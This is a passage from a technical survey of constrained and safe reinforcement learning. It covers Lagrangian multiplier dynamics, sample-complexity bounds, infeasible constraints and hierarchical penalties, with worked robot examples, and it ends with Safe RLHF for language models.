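A single multiplier applies the same penalty weight in every state, so it can make a policy too cautious in open space and not cautious enough near a hazard. Some designers instead require safety from every starting state, which calls for a separate multiplier λ(s) for each one. When states are continuous, a neural network has to supply these multipliers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why using a network makes the oscillation worse.

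A network generalises, so raising the penalty in one state also raises it in similar states. Suppose a network with one weight w gives a multiplier of w at the edge of a hazard and 0.8w a metre away. An excess at the edge that raises w by 10 also raises the multiplier a metre away by 8, even if that position is safe. The policy then avoids the whole area, and new batches contain few states near the edge. Updates from safe states can now lower w, which removes the penalty at the edge even though the edge is as dangerous as before. Zhang and colleagues call this forgetting, and it can send the policy back towards the hazard.

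The usual gradient step on the network's weights also changes the multipliers by the wrong amounts. If λ(s) = 3w, the gradient with respect to w is three times the excess, and λ changes three times as much as w. A step that should raise the multiplier by 10 therefore raises it by 90. In a network with many layers, this distortion differs from state to state.

Their method therefore calculates a target for each state,

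λ_target(s) = max( λ(s) + ρF(s), 0 ),

and trains the network to predict it by ordinary regression. F(s) measures future constraint violations from state s, and ρ is the weight of a quadratic penalty that they also add to the policy's objective. As in the single-multiplier version, the penalty reacts to a violation before the multiplier has caught up. They prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions, and report higher returns and better safety than earlier methods when they combine the network with SAC.

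The choice of F affects whether the multipliers can decrease again. One option in the paper is the discounted number of future violations, which must be zero. This number is never negative, so the target can rise but never fall, and a critic that overestimates the danger in a state can permanently raise the penalty there. This is also another constraint that no policy can satisfy strictly, so Slater's condition fails and a finite optimal multiplier may not exist. Measures that become negative in safe states, such as the negative of the distance by which a car clears an obstacle, let the penalty decrease when the policy satisfies the constraint with a margin.

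## Constraint violations while the transitions are being learned

The convergence rates in the previous section count exact gradients, so they leave out the runs a learner needs to learn the transitions. The learner may exceed its cost limit during those runs, and its final policy may also exceed the limit because of estimation errors. Researchers have proved guarantees of different strengths for this setting, in which each run, or episode, has a fixed number of steps H.

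Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy must have a return within ε of the best safe return and an expected cost of at most d + ε. Strict feasibility allows the same loss of return but requires the final policy's expected cost to be at most d. A stronger guarantee applies this limit of d to every policy used during learning, not only the final one. All three guarantees hold only with high probability, because any learner can draw a misleading sample.

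### Learning transitions by counting

If a learner has taken action a in state s on n occasions and reached s′ on k of them, it estimates P(s′ | s, a) as k/n. The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true probability. For the fast route's hazard probability of 0.2, the standard error is 0.4/√n.

The table shows how often the two-route robot goes fast if its estimate of the hazard probability is exactly 0.2 and it allows for two standard errors on either side. As before, a cautious robot assumes the highest probability in that range and an optimistic robot assumes the lowest.

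| Fast trips so far | Range for the hazard | Cautious: share of fast runs | Cautious: true cost | Optimistic: share of fast runs | Optimistic: true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.056 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.12 to 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.071 | 0.83 | 0.167 |
| 1,600 | 0.18 to 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.091 | 0.56 | 0.111 |

Caution lowers the robot's return by 0.86 after 100 fast trips and by 0.27 after 1,600. The optimistic robot breaks the limit in every row, but it learns faster. With the policies in the second row, it would make about 83 fast trips in its next 100 runs, compared with 36 for the cautious robot.

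Caution can also prevent learning altogether. Before its first trip, the robot has to allow for a hazard probability of 1. It can still go fast in a tenth of its runs, but only because it knows the slow route is safe. If it knew nothing about the slow route either, no policy would be certain to meet the limit.

Efroni and colleagues use optimistic linear-programming algorithms, which keep the true best policy among the permitted ones in every episode and never underestimate its value. Mistakes caused by optimism tend to correct themselves. A policy's constraint cost can far exceed the learner's estimate only if the policy visits states and actions that the learner has rarely tried, and those visits reduce the learner's uncertainty.

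A learner can be optimistic simply by adding a bonus to the reward of each state-action pair and subtracting one from its cost. The bonus shrinks with more visits to the pair, and the learner plans as if its estimated transition probabilities were exact. In the work of Efroni and colleagues, this reduces the number of unknowns in the linear programme by a factor equal to the number of states, but makes the constant in the guarantee larger.

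### What exact safety costs in data

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove bounds for both kinds of final policy, with rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step. With S states and A actions, their algorithm needs about

- SAH³ / ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility
- SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²) episodes for strict feasibility,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here ζ is the Slater gap, the difference between the limit and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.5, the relaxed bound is 400,000 episodes. At ζ = 0.5 the strict bound is 160 million, and halving ζ quadruples it. The relaxed bound matches the best possible one for learning without any constraint, so a limit that the final policy may slightly exceed adds little to the data required.

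To meet the limit exactly, the learner has to aim for a lower one, d − Δ, with a margin Δ that covers its estimation error. The Slater gap determines how much return this can cost. Suppose the learner mixes the best safe policy with the policy of lowest cost, and gives the second a weight of Δ/ζ. The cost of the mixture is at most

(1 − Δ/ζ) d + (Δ/ζ)(d − ζ) = d − Δ,

so it meets the tighter limit. It gives up a share Δ/ζ of the difference in return between the two policies. That difference is at most H, so a margin of ζε/(2H) keeps the loss below ε/2. But the learner then has to estimate cost to within about ζε/H instead of ε. Replacing ε with ζε/H in the relaxed bound gives the strict one.

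For the two-route robot, ζ is 0.1, and a margin of 0.01 lowers the return by 0.3. Suppose instead that the hazard probability were 0.09 on the slow route and 0.11 on the fast one. The best policy would still choose each route half the time and earn 7, but ζ would be 0.01, and a margin of 0.001 would lower the return by the same 0.3. Keeping the loss to 0.3 would therefore require estimating the expected cost ten times as precisely, which takes 100 times as many runs.

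Relaxed feasibility avoids the dependence on the Slater gap ζ because the learner can use a slightly looser limit, d + ε/2. The best safe policy then has a slack of at least ε/2, which bounds the multiplier however small ζ is.

The extra data for strict feasibility is unavoidable in the worst case. Vaswani and colleagues proved this in 2022 for discounted problems, even for a learner with a simulator that can start from any state. Liu and colleagues point out that the result also applies to a learner without a simulator, because a simulator can always generate ordinary episodes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2026) proves matching upper and lower bounds for constraints on long-run averages, where strict feasibility also multiplies the number of samples by 1/ζ².

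Liu and colleagues' algorithm is a primal-dual method that plans inside an estimated model. It updates the model only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, and it rounds the multiplier to a grid. Both steps limit the number of possible policies so that one confidence statement can cover them all. But planning takes on the order of H⁴/ε⁴ multiplier updates under relaxed feasibility, or 160,000 in the example above. The strict version also requires ζ as an input, which the learner would have to estimate. Both versions return a mixture of all the policies used during learning, which has the drawbacks described in the previous section.

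### Violations that cancel and violations that add up

There are two ways to total the violations of the policies π₁, …, π_T that a learner uses over T episodes:

- signed violation = Σ (J_C(π_t) − d)
- strong violation = Σ max(J_C(π_t) − d, 0).

Suppose the two-route robot alternates between episodes in which it always goes fast, at a cost of 0.2, and episodes in which it always goes slow, at a cost of 0. The terms of the signed sum alternate between +0.1 and −0.1, so the signed violation is zero after 1,000 episodes. The strong violation is 50, because it sums only the positive terms, which come from the 500 fast episodes.

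Regret, the total shortfall from the best safe return, also has a signed and a strong version. A fast episode earns 3 more than the best safe policy and a slow one earns 3 less, so the signed regret is zero and the strong regret is 1,500. The robot can therefore have zero signed regret and zero signed violation without ever using a good policy.

Efroni and colleagues drew this distinction for constrained MDPs in 2020. They proved that strong regret and strong violation grow no faster than √T for their linear-programming methods. For their Lagrangian methods, they could prove √T bounds only on the signed totals, and they left open whether stronger bounds were possible. The oscillation described in the previous section explains the difference. A linear programme returns a policy that meets the limit according to its estimates, so any violation comes from estimation error, whereas a Lagrangian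 learner may choose a policy with twice the permitted cost even if its model is perfect.

Signed bounds can hold even if the limit is uncertain. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) considers a learner, such as a car on unfamiliar roads, that must estimate the limit from samples. The learner can use the strict or the lenient end of its confidence range. Signed regret and signed violation grow as √T with either end, so the choice affects only the constants. The strict end reduces violations but can increase regret.

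Later work answered the open question from 2020. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026), which proposes the FlexDOME algorithm, compares the results. In 2023, Müller and colleagues obtained √T strong bounds with an augmented Lagrangian, but their method had to be given a safe policy at the start. Stradi and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues removed that requirement in 2025, but without a guarantee for the final policy. Müller and colleagues (2024) and Kitamura and colleagues (2024) used regularisation to prove such a guarantee, but with much slower rates.

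| Method | Strong violation | Strong regret | Episodes needed to halve average regret | Guarantee for the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues (2023) | √T | √T | 4 times as many | no |
| Stradi and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues (2025) | √T | √T | 4 times | no |
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | T^0.93 | T^0.93 | 20,000 times | yes |
| Kitamura and colleagues (2024) | T^(6/7) | T^(6/7) | 128 times | yes |
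| FlexDOME (2026) | nearly constant | T^(5/6) | 64 times | yes |

The rates omit logarithmic factors, and the fourth column is calculated from the exponents. In the 2024 result of Müller and colleagues, the total grows as T^0.93, so the average per episode falls only as T^(−0.07). The result therefore mainly shows that a Lagrangian method can have a strong guarantee at all.

### A safety margin that shrinks

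FlexDOME combines the entropy bonus and the quadratic term on the multiplier from the previous section with a safety margin ε_t that decreases over time. In episode t, its step size η_t is t^(−5/6), and the weight τ_t of both regularisation terms is t^(−1/6). The margin also shrinks as t^(−1/6), apart from a slowly growing logarithm. In the signs used here, each episode has five steps:

1. Estimate rewards, costs and transition probabilities from all earlier visits, and add optimistic bonuses.
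2. In the estimated model, compute the current policy's cost Ĵ_C and the value Q(s, a) of each action, which is the expected total of r − λc plus the entropy bonuses.
3. Prepare the next policy by multiplying each probability π(a | s) by exp(η_t Q(s, a)) and rescaling so that the probabilities in each state add up to 1.
4. Change λ to (1 − η_tτ_t)λ + η_t(Ĵ_C − (d − ε_t)), then move it to the nearest value between 0 and 4H/ζ.
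5. Run the current policy, the one from step 2, for one episode and add its visits to the counts.

The upper end of the range in step 4 comes from the Slater bound on the multiplier, so this algorithm also requires the Slater gap or a lower bound on it.

Once the margin is small enough for some policy to meet the tightened limit, the excess cost in episode t is at most

max(0, learning error + regularisation error − ε_t).

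The learning error includes both the policy's distance from its target and the errors in the estimated model. Zuo and colleagues prove that both shrink at least as fast as t^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors. If the margin shrinks at the same rate but from a higher level, it eventually exceeds the sum of the two errors in every episode, and the strong violation stops growing. Earlier methods used margins whose total offset the total error. That works for signed violation, but under strong violation a large margin in one episode cannot make up for an excess in another.

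The margin also explains the regret. By the mixing argument above, it lowers the return by at most Hε_t/ζ per episode. The margin shrinks as t^(−1/6), and the sum of t^(−1/6) over T episodes is about 1.2 T^(5/6). If the two-route robot started with a margin of 0.05, the margin would be 0.025 after 64 episodes and 0.005 after a million. At a shadow price of 30, the loss per run would fall from 1.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.15.

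The violation is nearly constant in T, but the constant may be huge. For each early episode, while the margin is still too large, the proof uses the maximum excess, H. The number of these episodes grows at least as fast as H⁹, which is about 2 million for H = 5.

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps. When the limit was uncertain, FlexDOME's violations stayed close to zero throughout, while an ordinary primal-dual method and Kitamura and colleagues' method oscillated and kept accumulating violations. With a known limit, FlexDOME was again safer but had slightly more regret than Kitamura and colleagues' method.

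The experiments used only 0.00001 times the theoretical margin, to make the algorithm less conservative. Without this scaling, the margin would start above 40 if its problem-dependent constant is at least 1, although the total cost of an episode in these problems cannot exceed 5. The results therefore support combining regularisation with a small margin, but they do not test the margin that the proof requires.

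### Starting from a policy known to be safe

FlexDOME offers no protection in its first episodes, but a learner that already knows a safe policy can stay within the limit from the start. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* analyses a mixing rule that Stradi and colleagues introduced in 2025. Before each episode, the learner chooses an optimistic candidate policy and computes an upper bound w on its expected cost, using pessimistic estimates of costs and transitions. If w exceeds d, the learner uses the safe policy for the whole episode with probability

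q = (w − d) / (w − β),

and otherwise uses the candidate. Here β is an upper bound on the safe policy's cost and must be below d. The expected cost is then at most qβ + (1 − q)w, which equals d.

For the two-route robot, the slow route is a safe policy with β = 0. If the candidate always takes the fast route, w is 1 before the first fast trip, so q is 0.9 and the robot takes the fast route in 10% of runs. After 100 fast trips, w has fallen to 0.28 and the robot takes it in 36% of runs, as in the table above.

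A demonstrated policy can play the same role, but the usual two-route expert is a poor choice. With β = 0.09, q starts at 0.989, so the robot can try the candidate in only about 1% of runs. The robot also needs evidence that the expert is safe. About 3,300 recorded runs would reduce two standard errors of the expert's average cost to 0.01, which is just enough to show that the cost is within the limit but leaves no known margin. Establishing a margin of 0.005 would take about 13,000 runs. A very cautious expert is more useful here, even if its return is low, because room to experiment matters more to the learner than a good policy to copy.

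Let m be the known margin, d − β. The 2026 paper proves that regret under this mixing rule grows as √T/m, even if rewards change arbitrarily between episodes. Its new algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a safe policy with a larger margin. It compares an optimistic estimate of the largest achievable margin, ζ, with a pessimistic estimate of the candidate's own margin. When the second is at least half the first, the candidate becomes the new safe policy. The mixing rule keeps every episode of this search within the limit, and regret falls to about

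√T/ζ + 1/(mζ).

Suppose the two-route robot knows the expert's margin of 0.01 exactly but does not yet know that the slow route has a margin of 0.1. Over a million episodes, √T/m is 100,000, while the new expression is 11,000. Both numbers omit logarithms and factors for problem size, so they are useful only for comparison.

No algorithm that stays safe in every episode can improve on this dependence on T, m and ζ, except by logarithmic factors. If the known margin is small, the learner can try unfamiliar, possibly unsafe actions in only a small share of episodes, so it takes a long time to find out which are safe.

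A learner that knows no safe policy in advance has to accept some violations. Another algorithm by Stradi and colleagues finds a safe policy during learning, with a total strong violation of order 1/ζ⁴, where ζ is the Slater gap. This bound is of order 10,000 for a gap of 0.1 and does not grow with the number of episodes. If the learner already knows a safe policy, the violation is zero with high probability.

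### When safe behaviour hides the danger

A learner that rarely violates its constraint gets little information about violations. Suppose the hazard on the fast route occurs on average only once in 1,000 trips but costs 200, so a fast trip still has an expected cost of 0.2. In 1,000 fast trips, the robot has a 37% chance of never meeting the hazard (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Its measured cost is then zero, and a Lagrangian learner keeps lowering the multiplier.

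The estimated standard error is also zero, so a range of two standard errors would make the fast route look perfectly safe. The confidence bounds of Efroni and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues therefore include an extra term proportional to 1/n. By a common rule of thumb, an event that has not occurred in n trials has a probability of at most 3/n, with 95% confidence. Here that limit is 0.003, which means an expected cost of up to 0.6 per fast trip, so a cautious robot could go fast in a sixth of its runs. Reducing the standard error of the cost to 0.01 would take about 400,000 fast trips, compared with 1,600 for the original hazard.

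Safer behaviour makes hazards harder to detect. If the robot goes fast in only a tenth of its runs, 1,000 runs contain about 100 fast trips, and the chance of seeing no hazard rises to 90%.

Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, call this the safety paradox. Their learner must avoid violations altogether, and it trains a critic to predict

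F(s) = E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps from state s to the first violation. They prove an upper bound on the critic's relative error that increases with the variance of N. They also show, under further assumptions, that a safer policy has a higher variance in states far from a violation. A higher bound does not have to mean a larger error, but their experiments suggest that the problem is real. On nearly all of 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, violations made up less than 1% of the data towards the end of training, and the cost of the supposedly safe policy still spiked from time to time.

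They address this by training a second policy to violate the constraint. When more than 95% of states in the data appear safe, this policy starts collecting half of the new samples. Two Lagrange multipliers limit the KL divergence between the policies, one in each direction, so the second policy visits dangerous states close to the main policy's usual path. The learner also reweights the samples to correct for which policy collected them.

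The share of violating samples rose about tenfold on most tasks. Yang and colleagues measured the critic's errors on four tasks and found them more tightly concentrated around zero. Of the nine methods they compared, this one had the lowest average cost over all 14 tasks, and its average return was almost equal to the highest.

The second policy breaks the constraint on purpose, so Yang and colleagues intend the method for simulators, where violations cause no damage. A robot that learns only in the real world would need another source of unsafe examples, such as the recordings of dangerous behaviour that OSIL uses.

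## Constraints that no policy can satisfy

A problem is called infeasible if no policy meets its limits. Most of the guarantees described so far assume that at least one policy meets them. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) states this assumption, and the zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues needs Slater's condition, which is stronger. A designer who does not know the transition probabilities cannot check either condition before training.

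Suppose the two-route robot's slow route also has a hazard, with probability 0.12. A robot that goes fast in a share x of runs now has an expected cost of 0.12 + 0.08x, so every policy breaks the limit of 0.1. The Lagrangian is 4 + 6x − λ(0.02 + 0.08x), and the two routes tie at λ = 75. With dual descent, a step size of 100 and a starting value of zero, the multiplier behaves like this:

| Updates so far | λ | Best route | Expected cost | Change in λ |
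|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | fast | 0.2 | +10 |
| 7 | 70 | fast | 0.2 | +10 |
| 8 | 80 | slow | 0.12 | +2 |
| 9 | 82 | slow | 0.12 | +2 |
| 1,000 | 2,064 | slow | 0.12 | +2 |

From the eighth update on, the robot takes the safest route it has, but λ keeps rising by 2 per update without limit. When λ is above 75, the dual function is 4 − 0.02λ, which has no minimum.

### What a runaway multiplier does to learning

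The rising multiplier harms this robot only because costs are estimated from sampled runs, and λ multiplies the noise in those estimates. Suppose the robot can also load its cargo in two ways that don't affect the hazard, and one earns 1 more than the other. Over 100 runs, the average cost has a standard error of about 0.03. At λ = 2,000, this becomes an error of 65 in the penalised return, which hides the difference of 1. The robot would need about 420,000 runs to reduce the error to 1, and this number grows with the square of λ.

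Roy and colleagues saw the effect in a simulated navigation task. For the first 7.5 million steps, they required the agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible. For the last 2.5 million, they replaced this with a constraint it could meet. The multiplier kept growing, the critic's errors diverged and performance collapsed.

A large multiplier also takes time to fall. If someone removed the hazard from the slow route after 1,000 updates, λ would fall by 10 per update, but the robot would keep taking the slow route for about 200 more updates before trying the fast one again.

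### Infeasible or slow to learn

Roy and colleagues used the impossible constraint to imitate one that an agent takes a long time to learn to satisfy. This works because the multiplier changes in the same way under both. In the original example, where the slow route is safe, a robot that still goes fast in 60% of runs has a cost of 0.12, so its multiplier also rises by 2 per update even though a safe policy exists.

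This happens in ordinary training too. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) requires a minimum task reward that an untrained agent cannot reach, so the multiplier grows at the start of every run. Many actor-critic methods are sensitive to the resulting large multipliers.

The size of the multiplier doesn't reliably show whether a constraint can be satisfied either, because it can be large even when a safe policy exists. If the slow route were safe and the fast one earned 1,000, the best multiplier would be 4,980. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to give each starting state its own multiplier, and proves that the multiplier goes to infinity wherever no policy is safe. It uses this to map the unsafe states, but the map depends on a heuristic threshold for what counts as infinite. The proof also does not show that a large multiplier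 means a state is infeasible.

Weak duality provides a sounder test. At λ = 65 the dual function is 3.5, so a safe policy could earn at most 3.5. Every policy in the example earns at least 4, so none is safe. However, the test requires the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies, and a learner that has not finished optimising has only the value for its current policy, which may be lower.

With few states and actions, the confidence ranges from the previous section can show whether the problem is infeasible. If the lowest cost under the most favourable plausible transitions is still above the limit, the problem is almost certainly infeasible. If the measured hazard on the slow route is 0.12, the robot needs about 1,060 slow trips before that estimate is two standard errors above 0.1.

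### How limits become impossible

A designer can set a risk limit of 0.1 without knowing that the safest route has a risk of 0.12. Expressing the limit as a frequency makes it easier to understand but no easier to meet. Roy and colleagues mention researchers who first trained without a constraint to find the range of costs. Such a run shows the cost of pursuing reward, but whether a limit can be met depends on the lowest achievable cost.

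Some starting states may also make a violation unavoidable. If 12% of a car's runs start too close to an obstacle for it to stop in time, no policy can keep the collision rate at 10%. A policy can itself lead the car into such a state. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an emergency braking policy that checks only whether the next step is safe, and so lets the car continue until a collision is unavoidable.

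Limits can conflict even when each is achievable separately. In the earlier robot example, if the safe route takes 30 minutes and the fast one takes 10, a limit of 18 minutes on the average trip requires x to be at least 0.6, but the hazard limit requires x to be at most 0.5. At x = 0.55 the policy breaks both limits, so both multipliers rise. The hazard multiplier pushes the robot towards the slow route, while the time multiplier pushes it towards the fast one.

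Roy and colleagues found a milder form of conflict with five behavioural limits. Their agent met each limit when trained on it alone. When trained on all five, it still met them but failed completely at its main task. They later added a constraint on success and found a policy that met the limits and did the task, so the two were compatible.

Sometimes a safe policy exists but the learner's policy class doesn't contain it. The bell-curve policies described earlier, for example, cannot meet a limit of zero on dangerous turns, even if a deterministic policy could. The safety guarantee in *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (2021) assumes that the policy class contains policies that are safe enough.

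Learning from demonstrations can also introduce constraints that no policy can satisfy. Andrews and colleagues point out that a robot learning to walk from recordings of a human has different limbs, motors and dynamics. A requirement to stay close to the human's movements may then conflict with a requirement to stay upright. They also discuss an imitation method in which the user sets a minimum return. The method compares this minimum with a critic's estimate that changes during training, so the constraint can be impossible at one point and achievable at another. A wrongly inferred constraint can also be impossible to satisfy, such as a limit of zero based on too few recordings.

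### The closest feasible problem

The augmented Lagrangian method, used earlier to stop oscillation, behaves predictably on some infeasible problems. In the version considered here, the quadratic penalty has a fixed weight β, and each policy search is followed by the multiplier update λ ← max(0, λ + β(J_C(π) − d)).

For the robot with hazards on both routes, suppose β = 1,000 and λ starts at 0. The first search gives x = 0.69 and a cost of 0.175, so λ rises to 75. The second search gives x = 0. After that, λ rises by 20 with each update, but the policy no longer changes.

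The policy has solved the closest feasible problem, a term used in *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms* (Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor, 2025). This problem keeps the original objective but shifts the limits by the smallest amount that makes them achievable. The robot's limit becomes 0.12, and the best return within it is 4.

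They prove that on convex problems the method converges to this solution under mild conditions, even though the multipliers diverge. With a constant β, the gap between the current violation and the smallest possible one shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the number of updates. Under a further condition, the multipliers stay within a fixed distance of a steadily growing line, like the robot's, which grows by 20 per update. Earlier proofs covered quadratic programmes or needed assumptions that fail even in simple examples.

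The proof uses the dual function's convexity: each update is a step down the function, which becomes less steep on the way down. The slopes therefore approach the shallowest one available. For the robot, the shallowest slope is −0.02, which corresponds to the smallest possible excess.

Ordinary dual descent also ends on the slow route here, so this example does not show the benefit of the quadratic penalty. The benefit appears when hazards and travel time conflict. With the ordinary Lagrangian, the robot again keeps switching between the two pure routes, while with the augmented Lagrangian it settles on a mixture that minimises the sum of the squared violations.

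That mixture depends on the units. If the robot measures time in minutes, time violations are typically much larger numbers than hazard violations, and the method gives x = 0.600, with nearly all of the violation falling on the hazard limit. If it measures time in hours, x is 0.574. In a related example from the 2025 paper, writing the same linear constraints in three ways leads to three different closest problems.

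### Putting one constraint first

Few designers would want units to determine how much safety the robot gives up for speed. Andrews and colleagues (2026) give each group of constraints its own penalty weight, β_A for the less important group and β_B for the more important one, and let β_A/β_B shrink to zero. On convex problems, this method meets the important constraints exactly, then minimises the violation of the others, and only then optimises the objective. If all the constraints are compatible, it solves the original problem.

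Let s_A and s_B be the violations that minimise β_A s_A² + β_B s_B². Some policy meets the important constraints exactly and has a violation of s̃ on the others, for a total of β_A s̃². The minimum cannot be larger than this, so

s_B² ≤ (β_A/β_B) s̃²,

which goes to zero with the ratio. The rest of the proof shows that the algorithm follows these minimising violations as the weights change. For the robot, with the hazard limit first and time in hours, the solutions are:

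| β_A/β_B | Share of fast runs | Expected cost (limit 0.1) | Average trip (limit 18 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.115 | 18.5 |
| 1/10 | 0.522 | 0.104 | 19.6 |
| 1/100 | 0.503 | 0.101 | 19.9 |
| limit of 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 20.0 |

Andrews and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that learned to drive around a track from 1,000 expert trajectories. In some runs, a pedestrian stepped onto a crosswalk a short distance ahead. The expert braked at a random rate between 2 and 3, in the simulator's units, and did not always stop in time. The learned policy had to keep its total acceleration, including braking, below 2.5, and to brake at a rate of at least v²/(2D) when it saw a pedestrian, where v is its speed and D the free distance. At a speed of 1.5 and a distance of 0.4, this minimum is about 2.8, so the two requirements conflict.

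| Driver | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Hierarchical method, pedestrian first | 0% |
| Both constraints with equal weight | 14% |
| Acceleration limit only | 31% |

The car that had only the acceleration limit obeyed it but hit more pedestrians than the expert, because it could not brake hard enough. The car that weighted the two constraints equally broke both, though less than the expert did. The hierarchical car had no collisions in 2,000 test runs, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 0.15%. The experiment did not include a car that had only the pedestrian constraint, so the collision rates do not show how the hierarchy compares with dropping the acceleration limit. The hierarchy's intended advantage is that the car breaks that limit as little as possible.

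### What remains unproved for learned policies

The theorem assumes a convex problem, but the car's policy was a neural network, which makes the problem non-convex in the policy's parameters. A policy search can then stop at a point where every small change increases the violation, even though a safe policy exists elsewhere. The multiplier would grow just as it does when no policy can meet the limit. Andrews and colleagues observe that the convex theory still predicted the car's behaviour, and they leave richer policy classes and larger tests to future work.

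The theorem also requires the pedestrian constraint to be achievable. A real car has a maximum braking rate, so if a pedestrian appears close enough, no policy can satisfy even the most important constraint.

Unknown transitions are a separate difficulty. Training the car did not require estimating where an action leads, because the constraints apply to its actions in the recorded states and the designer derived the braking rule from known physics. In a CMDP with few states and known transitions, return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so the convex theorem applies. A learner with only sampled trajectories has to estimate the cost of every policy. With a constant β, the proof requires errors in λ to shrink faster than 1/k². The standard error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so the tenth update would need more than 10,000 times as many runs as the first. No result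 described here shows that the hierarchical method converges with ordinary batches.

### Caps, normalisation and looser limits

The simplest way to stop a multiplier from diverging is to cap it. At a multiplier of λ, the best policy for the Lagrangian has a cost at most R/λ above that of the safest policy, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. This holds even if no policy can meet the limit. For the robot, R is 6, so a cap of 600 would keep the cost within 0.01 of the lowest achievable.

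Capping the Lagrange multiplier too low can be worse than not capping it. When the slow route was safe, the Slater bound suggested a cap of 60. With a hazard of 0.12 on that route, the robot prefers it only when the multiplier exceeds 75, so a robot capped at 60 would always take the fast route, with a constraint cost of 0.2.

High caps on the multiplier λ also slow the algorithms studied in theory. For long-run average rewards, Wei and colleagues use a cap of 18/ε when the policy may exceed the limit by ε. At ε = 0.1 the cap is 180, and their formula allows up to 324 million multiplier updates. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) instead fixes the multiplier at a value proportional to 1/ε when the Slater gap is unknown, and can then guarantee only that the violation is at most ε. Some augmented Lagrangian methods cap λ and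 raise the penalty coefficient β without limit, which makes each policy search numerically harder.

Normalisation keeps the policy updates bounded as λ grows. *CSPO* (2026) describes a version, taken from the work on PID control, that divides the whole objective by 1 + λ. This does not change which policy is best, but at λ = 2,064 the reward has a weight of only 0.05%, so it barely affects the policy updates.

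Roy and colleagues give constraint k the weight

exp(z_k) / ( exp(a₀) + Σ exp(z_j) ),

where each z rises and falls like a multiplier, a₀ is a constant, and the reward receives whatever weight remains. In their test with the impossible constraint, this kept the critic's errors bounded. Because the weights add up to one, however, a constraint that stays impossible will eventually take weight from the achievable constraints as well as from the reward.

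To protect the main task, they add a constraint that the agent must reach its goal in 99% of runs, and they give the reward either its own weight or that constraint's weight, whichever is larger. The agent then learned to do the task while meeting all five behavioural limits. But the added constraint can itself be impossible to satisfy, and 99% is another number someone has to choose.

Loosening the limit addresses the cause if the designer loosens it enough. Wei and colleagues loosen their limits by ε/4, and *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) loosens its limits by 3ε/8. These amounts are meant to absorb estimation errors in problems whose original limits are achievable. At ε = 0.04, the robot's limit would become 0.11 or 0.115, both still below 0.12. With a limit of 0.13, the robot could go fast in 12.5% of runs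 and earn 4.75, but someone would have to accept the higher risk. Roy and colleagues mention a method from 2020 that automatically softens a constraint if the agent has not met it after a set period. This method might soften a constraint that a slow learner would have met later.

A learner can also minimise cost first and consider reward only once the cost is within the limit, as the switching methods described earlier do. Ma and colleagues note that methods which look for a constraint-satisfying update at every step need a similar hand-designed recovery rule for steps where no such update exists. If no policy can meet the limit, the learner never considers reward. If the robot had two slow routes, both with a hazard of 0.12 but with rewards of 4 and 5, it would have no reason to choose the one with the higher reward.

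A second stage of training can correct this by maximising reward with the lowest measured cost as the new limit. That cost is an estimate, so the limit should be set slightly above it. If the robot measured 0.118 on a route whose true hazard is 0.12 and used that as the limit, the second stage would be infeasible too.

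## Constrained training of language models

A chat assistant should be helpful as well as harmless, since one that refuses every request is safe but useless. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy is a language model and the reward comes from a second model trained on human judgements. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a cost limit and a Lagrange multiplier in *Safe RLHF*, which they believed was the first work to combine RLHF with safe reinforcement learning.

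When a language model writes a single response, the transitions are known, because each new token (a word or part of a word) is appended to the text. The whole response can also be treated as one action. In a longer conversation, the transitions are unknown because they depend on the user's replies. The main unknown is the cost function. No sensor measures whether a response is harmful, so the learner has to infer this from people's comparisons of responses.

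Before RLHF starts, developers train a reference model π_ref to imitate demonstrations in the form of example answers. During RLHF, a penalty of β KL(π ‖ π_ref) keeps the policy close to π_ref. SCOPIL used the opposite direction of this divergence because it had only samples of the expert's behaviour. A reference model, by contrast, gives the probability of any response, so RLHF can heavily penalise answers that the reference model would hardly ever give.

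### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The crowdworkers then ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed answer to a dangerous question can therefore rank higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness.

The reward model gives each response y a score r(y). It learns from the helpfulness rankings using the same formula as OSIL's cost model, in which the probability that people prefer y to y′ is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))). The cost model learns from the harm rankings in the same way. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the cost model's training loss has a second term that pushes the cost above zero for responses labelled harmful and below zero for those labelled safe.

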